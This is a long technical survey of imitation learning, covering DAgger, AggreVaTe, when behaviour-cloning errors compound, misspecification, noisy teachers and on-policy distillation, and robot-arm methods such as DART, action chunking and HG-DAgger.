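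The handwriting test used about 6,600 words, cut into some 52,000 images of single letters. The learner read each word from left to right, with its guess at the previous letter as an extra input. It got 82% of letters right when it ignored the previous letter, and 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter but used its own guesses at test time. DAgger, which also trained it on its own guesses, raised this to 85.5%. The gain is smaller than in the games, probably because a wrong guess affects only 26 of the 154 inputs and doesn't change the image of the next letter. DAgger also needed almost no extra labeling work here, because the expert was just the list of correct letters.

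### AggreVaTe: learning what a mistake costs

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, use the example of a road beside a cliff to show how this can go wrong. Once a car has gone over the edge, steering is useless and the expert always answers "straight ahead", which is easy to copy. A learner that drives off the cliff immediately can therefore agree with the expert at almost every step.

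Their method, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), collects costs as well as states:

1. Pick a random step t.
2. Let the current learner act up to step t − 1. In the first round, the expert does this.
3. Try out some action at step t, for example a random one.
4. Let the expert finish the task, and add up the cost from step t to the end. This sum is the *cost-to-go*.
5. Add the state, the step, the action and the cost-to-go to the dataset, and retrain the learner to pick actions with a low cost-to-go.

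In the data, driving off the cliff now has a very high cost-to-go, while turning slightly late has a low one. Once the regret is negligible, the guarantee has the form J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + Tε_class. Here ε_class is the average extra cost-to-go, compared with the best available action, for the best policy in the learner's class on the collected data. The factor u is gone because the training loss already includes the extra cost-to-go of each mistake. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives a more general reason to want such information. A learner that can't copy the expert everywhere has to make some mistakes, and only interaction with the environment can show which ones do serious harm.

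The expert's cost-to-go can mislead a learner that is much less skilled. Suppose a short, narrow road between cliffs and a long, safe road lead to the same place. An expert who can drive the narrow road gets there sooner, so that road has a lower cost-to-go in the data. If no policy in the learner's class can stay on the narrow road, AggreVaTe will steer the learner onto it anyway, and the learner will eventually fall, even though it could have managed the safe road.

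AggreVaTe also collects data slowly. A run of 300 steps gives DAgger 300 labelled states, but it may give AggreVaTe only one cost. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest using DAgger to get a reasonable policy, then AggreVaTe to refine it.

### The price of an expert on call

The 20 rounds of Mario required the expert to label about 100,000 states. A planner can do this automatically, but it is a lot of work for a person. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) reduces the work by having the expert label one randomly chosen state per run. Interaction cannot beat cloning in general when labelling effort is counted in whole runs, but Li and Zhang prove that it can when effort is counted in single states. The proof requires realisability and a small u, and a label given on request must not take too many times more effort than a recorded one. On several of four simulated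 robot tasks, each 1,000 steps long, their method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

People also find it hard to label actions when they aren't in control. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) used DAgger to teach a 420-gram drone to dodge trees. While the drone flew itself, the pilot moved a joystick that had no effect on it. He tended to turn too hard because he couldn't see the effect of his commands, and he reacted late when the drone did something unexpected. The team added a line on the screen to show where each command would lead, and let him label the video afterwards at a third of its speed. After three rounds, the drone flew about 40 metres between failures in dense forest, compared with about 80 metres for the pilot. In many of the remaining failures, the drone turned away from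 one tree and hit another outside the camera's narrow view.

Laskey and colleagues found that such difficulties can outweigh the benefits. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more and, as in DAgger, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts on half-speed video, in an order that varied between students. The robot succeeded about 60% of the time when trained on all 60 demonstrations, and about 40% when trained on the first 20 and the 40 labelled attempts. When five of the students relabelled runs they had driven themselves, their labels matched their driving poorly, with a correlation of 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for forward and backward movement. The robot's mistakes also led it into positions that required complicated manoeuvres, such as backing out, which a good policy would rarely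 need. The experiment shows that DAgger can do worse than cloning with human teachers, but ten participants and one task are too few to show how often.

Letting the person steer some of the time doesn't necessarily help. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, say that random switching between person and learner feels like a delay in the controls, which people are sensitive to. A high β makes training safer by giving the person more control, but it also makes the data more like cloning data. In their driving simulator, DAgger became unstable in later rounds as β fell, possibly because the person's labels were getting worse. They replaced random switching with a system in which the driver decides when to take over.

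The learner also has to be in control while it still performs badly. A kart that falls off a virtual track does no damage, but a drone that hits a tree may break, and a car may hurt someone. The drone's pilot could therefore take over or force a landing, so the training data lacked the states just before a crash. The team argued that DAgger's guarantee still holds as long as the learner can find a policy that stays within the region the pilot considered safe. If the drone leaves this region after training, it will be in states where no one has shown it what to do.

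## Walker2d and BeamRider: when copying an expert does not compound errors

Keeping an expert available during training is worthwhile only if cloning gets much worse as tasks get longer. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) tested whether it does by cloning experts on short and long versions of the same task. In Walker2d, a simulated walking task, and BeamRider, an Atari game, the clone lost a share of the expert's reward that was no larger over 500 steps than over 50. They also proved that the clone's error does not grow quadratically with task length if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and the same policy is used at every step. Later studies have mostly looked at what happens when one of these conditions fails.

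### Four tasks at different lengths

Walker2d is a simulated two-legged figure that earns reward for moving to the right and staying upright. Its state is 17 numbers, and each action is six numbers that drive its joints. The expert was a small neural network that Foster and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by reward. In BeamRider, a shooting game, the expert was a ready-made network that uses the screen image to pick one of nine actions.

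For each task length T, Foster and colleagues collected n runs from the expert and trained a new network to predict the expert's actions. The new network started from random weights but had the expert's architecture, so some setting of its weights reproduces the expert exactly (realisability). The researchers also made the expert deterministic by always taking its average or most likely action.

They rescaled rewards so that the expert's average total stayed about the same at every episode length T. On this scale, a loss that grows in proportion to T looks flat, and one that grows with T² looks like a rising straight line. Walker2d's loss was flat. In BeamRider, the clone did slightly better in longer games, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples. For the same number of runs, 500-step games supply ten times as many states as 50-step games.

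In the other two tasks, Car and Dyck, the clone's loss grew with the length of the task, slightly in Car and clearly in Dyck. In Car, a car moves forward one square per step and changes lanes to avoid obstacles, and a crash ends its chance of reaching the goal. In Dyck, a small language model has to close a string of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues argue that longer versions of these tasks need a more complicated expert, which is harder to copy. Their rough measure of complexity, the logarithm of the product of the sizes of the expert's weight matrices, rose with length much more in Dyck than in Car. This fits their explanation, but in both tasks a single mistake can also ruin the whole run, and two tasks are too few to separate the effects.

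Spencer and colleagues had reported a similar Walker2d result in 2021. They cloned experts on seven standard control tasks, using 25 expert runs for each. Their Walker2d clone scored 5,349, compared with 5,496 for the expert. The widest gap was on Ant, a four-legged figure, where the clone scored 3,353 and the expert 4,186, with large variation between repetitions. Spencer and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers see in real robots. They also repeated experiments in which others had reported poor clones, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks.

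### Counting bad runs instead of bad steps

The T²ε bound starts from ε, the learner's error rate per step on the expert's states. Foster and colleagues start from P, the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. A simplified version of their argument assumes that the learner chooses from a finite list Π of deterministic policies that includes the expert's, and that training finds a policy that fits every recorded action.

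1. Until their first disagreement, learner and expert pass through the same states. P is therefore the same whether the expert acts and the learner is only asked for its choices, or the other way round. Recordings of the expert can measure P even though they contain none of the states that follow a mistake.
2. A run without a disagreement earns what the expert would earn. A run with one loses at most R, the largest total reward available in a run. The expected loss is therefore at most RP.
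3. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction P of runs fits all n recorded runs with probability (1 − P)^n. The probability that any policy this bad on the list does so is at most |Π|(1 − P)^n, which is at most |Π|e^(−nP).
4. Setting this last number equal to a small failure probability δ gives P ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The length T does not appear in step 4. If the maximum reward per step is 1, then R = T, and the expected loss grows only in proportion to T.

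The T²ε bound still holds. It sums error rates over all steps, so a run with 50 disagreements counts 50 times, whereas it counts only once in P. In Ross and Bagnell's three-state example, the learner can go wrong only at the first step, so P equals εT and the two bounds agree. But that example takes the learner's error rate as given. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that a learner that clones a single recorded run of that expert makes no mistakes.

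Real networks assign probabilities to actions, and developers usually train them with the *log loss*. At each step, this loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the expert's action. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total over a run measures how likely the network was to choose every one of the expert's actions. A network that gives the expert's action a probability of 99.9% at each of 500 steps gives the whole run a probability of only 61%. Training with the log loss therefore fits whole runs, although it looks like training on single steps. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

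J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where J now stands for expected reward, not cost. The bound also tolerates imperfect training, since a small excess in the log loss per run adds only a term of the order of R times that excess. The log loss is a sum over steps, however, so the same excess at every step still does more harm in a longer task. In the experiments, squared error worked about as well as the log loss on Walker2d and Car, so the choice of loss may matter less in practice than in the proof.

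Sharing one policy across all steps matters more. With a single network, the list Π is the same for a short task and a long one. Suppose instead that the learner picks a separate policy for each step, as in forward training, from M candidates each time. The list then contains M^T combinations, and log|Π| becomes T log M. If each step can earn up to 1, the two bounds have these orders:

- with sharing, T log|Π|/n
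- without sharing, T² log M/n

The table applies the simplified bound to 10,000 expert runs, a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05. All its figures are upper limits.

| | T = 50 | T = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| One policy: runs with a disagreement | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| One policy: expected loss | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Separate policies: runs with a disagreement | 6.9% | 69% |
| Separate policies: expected loss | 3.5 | 346 |

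Virtually all practical imitation learning uses one network for all steps, so the upper half of the table is closer to practice.

### A quadratic limit that still holds

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues proved in 2020 that no method beats quadratic growth in the worst case. For any learner, there is a task with |S| states on which its expected loss is at least of the order of |S|T²/n. This is true even if the learner can act for n runs and ask the expert about every state it reaches. Cloning a deterministic expert achieves the same rate, so DAgger cannot improve on that rate in the worst case.

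Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, explain where the T² comes from. At each step, the learner has about a |S|/n chance of making a mistake because it has not seen what the expert does in that state, and it cannot recover afterwards. The error rate ε in the T²ε bound is then about |S|/n, so the loss is on the order of |S|T²/n.

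This does not contradict Foster and colleagues, because the 2020 proof lets the expert's action in a state change from step to step. The learner then can't use what it sees in a state at step 40 to predict the expert's action in the same state at step 41, so it has to learn T separate policies. The worst case also includes unrecoverable mistakes. If the recoverability u is small, DAgger reduces the loss of a learner with separate policies from the order of T² log M/n to about uT log M/n.

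Interactive methods have much less to gain when the policy is shared. Foster and colleagues construct a task with only two states and two candidate policies on which every learner loses at least on the order of T/n, even when it can query the expert and u = 1. Therefore, no interactive method can improve on cloning's rate for all policy classes, though one may still do so for particular classes.

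Knowing how the world responds to actions also helps, because the learner can then plan how to return to familiar states. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues show that with exact knowledge of these responses, the best achievable worst-case error in imitating a deterministic expert grows as T^(3/2) instead of T².

Cloning is harder when the expert's choices are random. Even if the learner uses the same policy at every step, it may need on the order of T² expert runs to come close to such an expert when every step carries reward. Foster and colleagues prove that letting the learner query the expert during training does not remove this requirement in general. The number of runs needed falls to the order of T if no single action can change the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount.

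### Learners that cannot match the expert

Realisability is the condition least likely to hold outside the laboratory. It fails when no policy available to the learner matches the expert's, which is called *misspecification*. The learner's network may be too small, or the learner may lack information that the expert uses, as when a human driver hears a siren and a camera-based network doesn't.

Log loss can work badly under misspecification. Suppose a policy matches the expert in 999 runs out of 1,000 but gives zero probability to an action the expert takes in the other one. If that run is in the training data, the policy's log loss is infinite, and training will instead select a policy that is mediocre everywhere. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the damage can grow with the length T of a run even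 without zero probabilities. They measure how far the learner's runs are from the expert's by squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two have the same distribution. If the best available policy is at distance ε², minimizing log loss may select one whose distance is on the order of Tε².

Asking the expert for more labels doesn't necessarily prevent this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a loss step by step, including interactive ones, has a factor of order T in the worst case. A method that compares whole runs can avoid the factor in principle, but the computation is impractical. For one simple class of models, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth with T. These results concern matching the distribution of the expert's runs, which can be harder than earning as much reward as the expert.

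In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) found that a cloned policy's loss rose strongly with episode length T. They tested a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The expert saw the full physical state, while the learner saw only the last three observations. They varied T from 50 to 450 and rescaled rewards to a fixed range, as Foster and colleagues had done. DAgger's loss rose less, which Song and colleagues attributed to recoverability.

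A learner's errors depend partly on what it can observe. Suppose its sensor shows the wrong state in one step out of 1,000, each misreading leads to a wrong action, and earlier readings don't help. The learner then goes wrong at least once in about 5% of 50-step runs and 39% of 500-step runs. More recordings can't reduce these figures, because the missing information isn't in the learner's input.

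Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification, rather than a shortage of data, may be the more fundamental reason why cloning gets worse with length. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from a comparison with the flat curves of Foster and colleagues, who used different tasks and different experts. A cleaner test would give the same humanoid learner the full state and check whether the dependence on T disappears.

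### Learning the expert's values instead of its actions

A learner that can't copy every action may still learn which actions matter. Suppose an expert can pass a tree equally well on either side and chooses by some complicated habit. Predicting the choice may take a large network, but a small one can represent that both sides are equally good. The expert's *value function*, which is the cost-to-go from AggreVaTe with rewards in place of costs, contains this information.

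Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that a learner with an expert on call can succeed if it can represent this value function, even if it can't represent the expert's policy. Unlike AggreVaTe, their method, OVI, observes neither rewards nor costs. It works through the task one step at a time:

1. Run the policies already learned for earlier steps, and ask the expert what it would do in the states they reach.
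2. Among the candidate value functions, find the one by which the expert's actions look most superior to the learner's.
3. Shift the learner's policy towards actions that this function rates highly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and average the resulting policies.

If the expert's true value function is among the candidates, a policy that looks nearly as good as the expert under every candidate must earn nearly as much reward. Recordings of the expert alone are not enough to find such a policy. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with two candidate value functions where a learner that can't interact with the environment needs a number of expert runs proportional to the number of states, because its mistakes take it to states where it doesn't know which candidate is right.

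They also tested learners of different sizes on four standard control tasks. The expert's network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64. The offline methods received 10 expert runs, and the interactive methods had 10 rounds of labelling. They repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds. At full width, cloning and DAgger did well, but both got worse as the learner shrank. OVI did best overall and still performed well with two units per layer. An offline method that also learns values generally deteriorated faster than OVI.

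DAgger's decline shows that querying the expert is not enough if the learner still tries to copy every action. But the experiment did not vary task length, so it is not evidence about compounding errors. It also used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all steps. The guarantee for the full version allows the number of expert queries to grow as T⁵ or faster, so the proven advantage is in what the network has to represent, not in how well the method handles long tasks.

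### Experts that make mistakes

Misspecification can't explain every advantage of interaction. In *on-policy distillation*, a student language model writes text and a teacher model gives feedback on each word or word fragment. This method often works better than cloning, even when student and teacher have the same architecture. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, propose that the teacher's mistakes are the reason. In their model, the teacher follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and a noise policy with probability η. The student has to match the good policy but only sees the mixture of the two.

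When a student learns only from recordings, the number of runs it needs can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(T+2). For T = 100, this factor is about 3 at 1% noise, 190 at 5% and nearly 8 billion at 20%. In the worst case, the decisive state can be reached only through a long series of correct actions, so the noisy teacher hardly ever gets there. A student that acts for itself can reach that state and ask the teacher what to do there.

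The theorems cover new variants of on-policy distillation and depend on conditions, although the paper's title calls on-policy distillation optimal. If the student knows the noise level and the noise policy, an algorithm called NAIL needs at most on the order of T² rounds. Any method needs at least on the order of T rounds in some tasks, so NAIL is optimal only up to a factor of about T. A second algorithm doesn't need to know the noise, and the number of rounds it needs doesn't depend on T. This guarantee requires that the good policy is deterministic and that the noise is not too strong or concentrated on a few actions. Under those conditions, the rate is optimal up to constant factors for a fixed noise level and spread.

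Sriraman and colleagues trained small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With an uncorrupted teacher, plain cloning learned fastest. They then corrupted each of the teacher's outputs with probability 0.2, and all of its outputs after a first error. Cloning and the standard forms of on-policy distillation learned nothing in over a million interactions, while two practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. These versions differ from standard distillation mainly in having the student always pick its most likely output during training. On school mathematics problems, with a student about a quarter of the teacher's size, interaction beat cloning even with the ordinary teacher, though one would expect that result from misspecification too.

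### When to expect compounding

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, according to whether the learner can represent the expert and whether the expert visits the states the learner will reach. They assume unlimited data, so any remaining error ε comes from the learner's limitations.

In the *easy* regime, the learner can represent the expert, and enough recordings drive ε to zero. In the *Goldilocks* regime, the learner can't represent the expert, but the expert visits every state that the learner visits, if only rarely. Let C be the largest ratio, across states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. The extra cost of cloning is then at most CuTε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. In the earlier pavement example, the robot learner was on the grass 50 times as often as the human driver, so C is at least 50. If C stays fixed as tasks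 get longer, the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T, though the factor may be large. With a simulator, training can reduce this factor without further help from the expert by giving more weight to the recorded states that the learner visits most.

In the *hard* regime, the learner can't represent the expert and also reaches states that the expert never visits. Recordings then can't rule out a cost of the order of T²ε. Together with the later results, this gives the following conditions for a learner that works only from recordings:

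| Condition | What theory allows as tasks get longer |
|---|---|
| Deterministic expert that the learner can represent, one policy for all steps | Loss in proportion to T |
| The same expert, but a separate policy for each step and no way back from mistakes | Loss up to the order of T² |
| Expert that the learner can't represent, but C and u stay small | Loss in proportion to T |
| Expert that the learner can't represent, and states that the expert never visits | Loss up to the order of T² |
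| Noisy expert, with the aim of matching its clean policy | Number of recordings needed may grow exponentially |

A robot that learns from a camera and a human driver's recordings probably belongs in the fourth row. Even there, T² is only an upper limit, and a robot that steers back from the grass by luck or by generalising well may stay far below it. Developers who can run their agent safely can check whether its errors compound by training it on the same number of expert runs at several task lengths. If the share of reward it loses rises with length, either its errors are compounding or the longer task is harder to learn. Comparing it with a learner that sees everything the expert sees would help tell which.

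## Robot arms: small errors in continuous movement

A robot arm's action is a list of numbers, such as the position its hand should move to next, and a learner almost never reproduces such numbers exactly. This is a problem for the proof by Foster and colleagues that cloning losses need not compound, because the proof relies on counting the runs in which learner and expert disagree at least once, and with an arm that is practically every run. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of a learner that estimates a curve with a slope of at most 1 from n exact points. The learner's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but its chance of hitting the exact value at a new point stays at zero.

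Small disagreements are not always harmful. The Walker2d clone also had continuous actions, but the share of the expert's reward it lost was no larger on long walks than on short ones. The harm depends on whether a small error shrinks or grows after it occurs.

### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Suppose a learner moves an arm's hand along a planned path and adds an error of 0.001 metres, or one millimetre, in the same direction at every step. Each step also multiplies the existing deviation by a factor a. If e_t is the deviation after t steps, then

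e_(t+1) = a e_t + 0.001.

The table gives the deviation in metres for a hand that starts exactly on the path.

| Factor per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.16 | 138 |

The deviation stays just below one centimetre with a factor of 0.9, but passes one metre at step 49 with a factor of 1.1. Halving the learner's error to half a millimetre delays this by only seven steps.

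Control engineers call a system *stable* when deviations die out. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strict version of this idea. Take two copies of a system, start them in different states and send them different commands. The system is stable if the gap between them at step t + 1 is never more than

Cρ^t × (gap at the start) + the sum over k = 1, …, t of Cρ^(t−k) × (difference between the commands at step k),

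where C is at least 1 and ρ is less than 1. The effect of any one difference therefore fades exponentially. Some systems are stable on their own, while others are stable only when someone controls them, like a broom that stays upright only while a hand balances it. Many robot arms behave like the first kind because a fast built-in controller pulls the hand towards whatever position the policy last requested.

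If the system is stable with the learner in control, and the learner's commands don't change too sharply with the state, the learner's error in use is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states. The constant doesn't depend on T. But recordings alone may not be enough to determine whether the learner's policy keeps the system stable.

### A stable system, a stable expert and an unstable copy

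Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this ignorance can lead to very large errors. They construct a family of tasks in which the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Some learner can achieve a small error ε on the expert's states in every task. But for any method that produces a *simple* policy, the family contains a task where the policy's error over a run of T steps is at least of the order of 1.05^T ε, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

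A policy is simple in this sense if it reacts only to the current state, its average command changes smoothly with the state, and any randomness in its commands is the same in every state. The result holds however the learner uses the recordings, so it covers both behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning from recordings by a learner that knows the reward function.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in the recordings. Each has a state with two coordinates, x and y, and takes two commands, u and v. With one choice of the proof's free parameter, they are:

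- **System A:** next x = 1.5x + 0.75y + u, and next y = −0.75x + v
- **System B:** next x = −0.875x + 0.75y + u, and next y = v

If u and v are both zero, any deviation eventually dies out in either system. The expert knows which system it is controlling and brings both coordinates to zero in a single step. The learner gets into trouble as follows:

1. In the recordings from this part of the task, x is always zero. The expert then uses u = −0.75y and v = 0 in both systems, so the recordings don't reveal which system produced them.
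2. A learner that copies the expert must also respond to y with −0.75y. Its response to x is a guess, so its command is u = ax − 0.75y for some number a.
3. The two terms in y now cancel. Each step multiplies x by 1.5 + a in system A and by a − 0.875 in system B.
4. Deviations shrink in system A only if a lies between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system B only if it lies between −0.125 and 1.875. No value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes x grow by a factor of 1.1875 per step in either system.

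Half the runs begin in another part of the task, where the expert's command follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. This approximation introduces the first small error in x. An error of 0.001 that grows by a factor of 1.1875 per step reaches 1 in about 40 steps.

Sending no commands would be safe in both systems, but it would not copy the expert. In system A, y normally keeps x stable. The expert cancels this influence and corrects x directly. The learner copies the cancellation from the recordings but has to guess the correction.

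Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on a simulated system of this kind. During training, a cloned network's error on held-out expert data fell while its error when controlling the system rose. Choosing the network with the lowest error on that data would have given a developer one of the worst controllers. Random commands did better than every learned policy, because the system always returned to rest by itself.

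The result has several exceptions. A learner that knows how the system responds to commands can rule out policies that would make it unstable, although the computation may be impractical. A policy with memory can avoid exponential error growth by comparing two successive states to work out whether it is in system A or B, then correcting x accordingly. Policies that jump abruptly between commands, or whose randomness depends on the state, can also avoid exponential growth in this construction. If the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path, plain cloning's error in use grows at most in proportion to T for a given error on the expert's states.

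None of the more complicated policies helps in general if the system is unstable on its own. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of any learner that has only the expert's recordings can then double at every step, up to a ceiling. Their construction needs a state with many coordinates, 43 for a task of 100 steps. This is a worst case, but it means that some tasks require data other than the expert's recordings.

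### Disturbing the expert on purpose

One way to collect data on correcting errors is to push the robot off course while the expert is controlling it. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) does this by adding random noise to the expert's commands before they reach the robot. This avoids Pomerleau's problem with deliberate swerves, because the noise causes the deviation and the recording contains only the expert's own command, which corrects it.

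The noise should resemble the mistakes that the trained robot will make. DART estimates these in rounds:

1. Collect some demonstrations and train a policy on them.
2. Compare the policy's commands with the expert's on demonstration data, and measure how large the differences are and in which directions they point.
3. Generate noise with the same pattern, scaled to the error that the developers expect from the final policy.
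4. Collect new demonstrations with this noise, add them to the data and retrain.

DART adds noise to the expert's actions. If the learner often misjudges the elbow but rarely the wrist, most of the noise goes to the elbow. Unlike DAgger, DART never lets the half-trained learner control the robot while data is being collected. On a simulated humanoid with 17 controls, DART performed as well as DAgger and needed a third of the computing time. The noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by 5%, while the policies DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less than the expert.

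DART also helped with human experts. Four people taught a Toyota robot to push groceries aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a bottle of mustard. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, followed by 30 more with each method. The robot succeeded in 79% of trials after training with DART and in 49% after ordinary cloning. Doubling the noise variance lowered DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because the noise made the task harder for the people. Four teachers are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but the robot did improve, whereas in the earlier experiment a robot got worse after students labelled its mistakes on video. Unlike those students, people using DART stay in control of the robot and see the effect of what they do.

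Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, argue that the noise doesn't need to imitate the learner. In their method, some demonstrations are clean and the rest have noise of the same strength in every direction. They prove that if the expert keeps the system stable, and the system and policies are smooth, then

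error in use ≤ constant × (T/σ²) × error on the demonstrations,

where σ is the strength of the noise and both errors are sums of squared differences. The system need not be stable on its own. This gets around the doubling result because the recordings no longer come from the undisturbed expert.

Plain noise is enough because it enters the system through the commands, as the learner's mistakes do. If the system magnifies errors in some direction, it also magnifies the noise in that direction, so the recordings contain the most examples of recovery where the learner most needs them. In directions where the noise has little effect, mistakes also grow slowly. The clean demonstrations are necessary because noise shifts the robot's average path slightly, and a learner trained only on disturbed runs would learn less about the undisturbed path.

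In simulated running and walking tasks, this method did about as well as DAgger and DART or better, although it collected all its data before training. Laskey and colleagues had found that plain noise worked badly, perhaps because they used stronger noise. For the six joints of the simulated cheetah, the strongest noise that Zhang and colleagues describe was about 0.4 per joint on a scale from −1 to 1. The plain noise in the DART experiments had a standard deviation of 1, which would often push a command outside the permitted range. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even moderate noise may be unsuitable for very delicate work.

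### Several actions from one look

Most current robot policies predict a sequence of actions from each observation, and the robot carries out several of them before observing again. This method, called *action chunking*, often raises success rates by tens of percentage points, even though the robot can't respond to its errors between observations.

Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit through stability. In the example with systems A and B, the learner does damage by reacting wrongly to a deviation. It can't react while it carries out a fixed sequence, so a system that is stable on its own reduces the deviation. Suppose that each new look leads the learner to magnify a deviation fivefold, and that each blind step then multiplies it by 0.9. It takes 16 blind steps for the deviation to become smaller than it was before the look. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the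 error in use is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on T. The proof assumes that the learned policy is stable in the learner's implicit model of the system, even if that model is wrong.

The experiments fit this account. In Tool Hang, a simulated task in which an arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it, carrying out longer chunks of actions greatly increased success. Predicting long chunks but using only the first action didn't have the same effect. The arm was stable on its own because a built-in controller followed the position commands it received. Chunking severely hurt performance on the simulated cheetah, which has no such controller.

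Two papers from August 2026 dispute that stability is the main reason chunking works in practice. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunking with *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. Unlike chunking policies, delayed policies don't commit to a sequence of actions or make fewer decisions. The table gives success rates in per cent for the best chunk length or delay. In the last column, a chunking policy chooses each action with a random delay.

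| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the delay alone more than matched chunking, partly because people pause. In one task, the demonstrator reaches a drawer handle, waits for several steps and then pulls. A policy that receives only the current observation has no record of how long it has been waiting, so it may pull too early or too late. An observation from before the pause contains better information about when to pull. In the Libero-90 recordings, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action best.

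Pauses can explain only part of the benefit of chunking, because chunking also helped on tasks where a policy without memory predicted the human's actions almost as well. Lazzati and colleagues attribute some of the remaining benefit to a reduction in compounding error, since an older observation comes from a time when the robot had drifted less. In their worst-case analysis, the error of a policy that acts on the present state can double at every step. With chunks or delays of ten steps, it grows by at most about 27% per step if the policy predicts the expert's later actions equally well. The results on the other tasks in the table required a further explanation. A chunking policy learns to predict the same action from observations of many different ages, and using all these predictions seems to give some of the robustness of a group of separate models. The success of random delays supports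 this explanation.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes memory more. The researchers trained policies that saw only the two latest camera frames and predicted 15 actions, then varied how many of these the robot carried out before looking again. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best in all four simulated tasks. With demonstrations from automated experts that reacted only to what the policy could also see, looking again after every action was best or nearly so. When the researchers added hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements to the automated expert in a furniture task, longer sequences became useful again.

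Giving the policy more memory also removed the need for long sequences. In a physical test, a robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle. With two frames of memory, it succeeded in 50% of trials when it looked again after two actions and 75% when it looked again after eight. With eight frames, the longer sequence hurt instead, and success fell from 90% to 60%. A second task, slipping a piece of paper into a small bag, showed a similar reversal. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between the best result with short memory (75%) and with long memory (90%) could be chance. The reversal is more convincing because it also appeared in all the simulated tasks.

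These findings don't refute those of Zhang and colleagues, whose Tool Hang expert was an automated policy with no human pauses to copy. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why the results differ. The Tool Hang expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs may have made the recorded behaviour depend on hidden information. The learner also had few demonstrations. In Zeng and colleagues' furniture task, a learner with 100 demonstrations from a memoryless expert did best when it carried out four actions at a time, but this advantage disappeared with 200 or more demonstrations. Stability therefore probably matters most when data are scarce, while a policy that copies people also benefits from carrying out actions in chunks because it lacks their memory.

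### A person who takes over

Noise produces mistakes that developers can specify in advance, but a trained arm also makes mistakes that nobody anticipated. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner acts until a person decides that it is in trouble. The person takes over, brings the system back to a good state and returns control, and the recorded recovery becomes training data. The person can feel the effect of each command, unlike the drone pilot, whose joystick had no effect on the drone. Kelly and colleagues also measured risk by the network's uncertainty about its actions, and learned a threshold that helps predict where the trained policy will be unsafe. In simulated and real driving, HG-DAgger did better than both DAgger and cloning.

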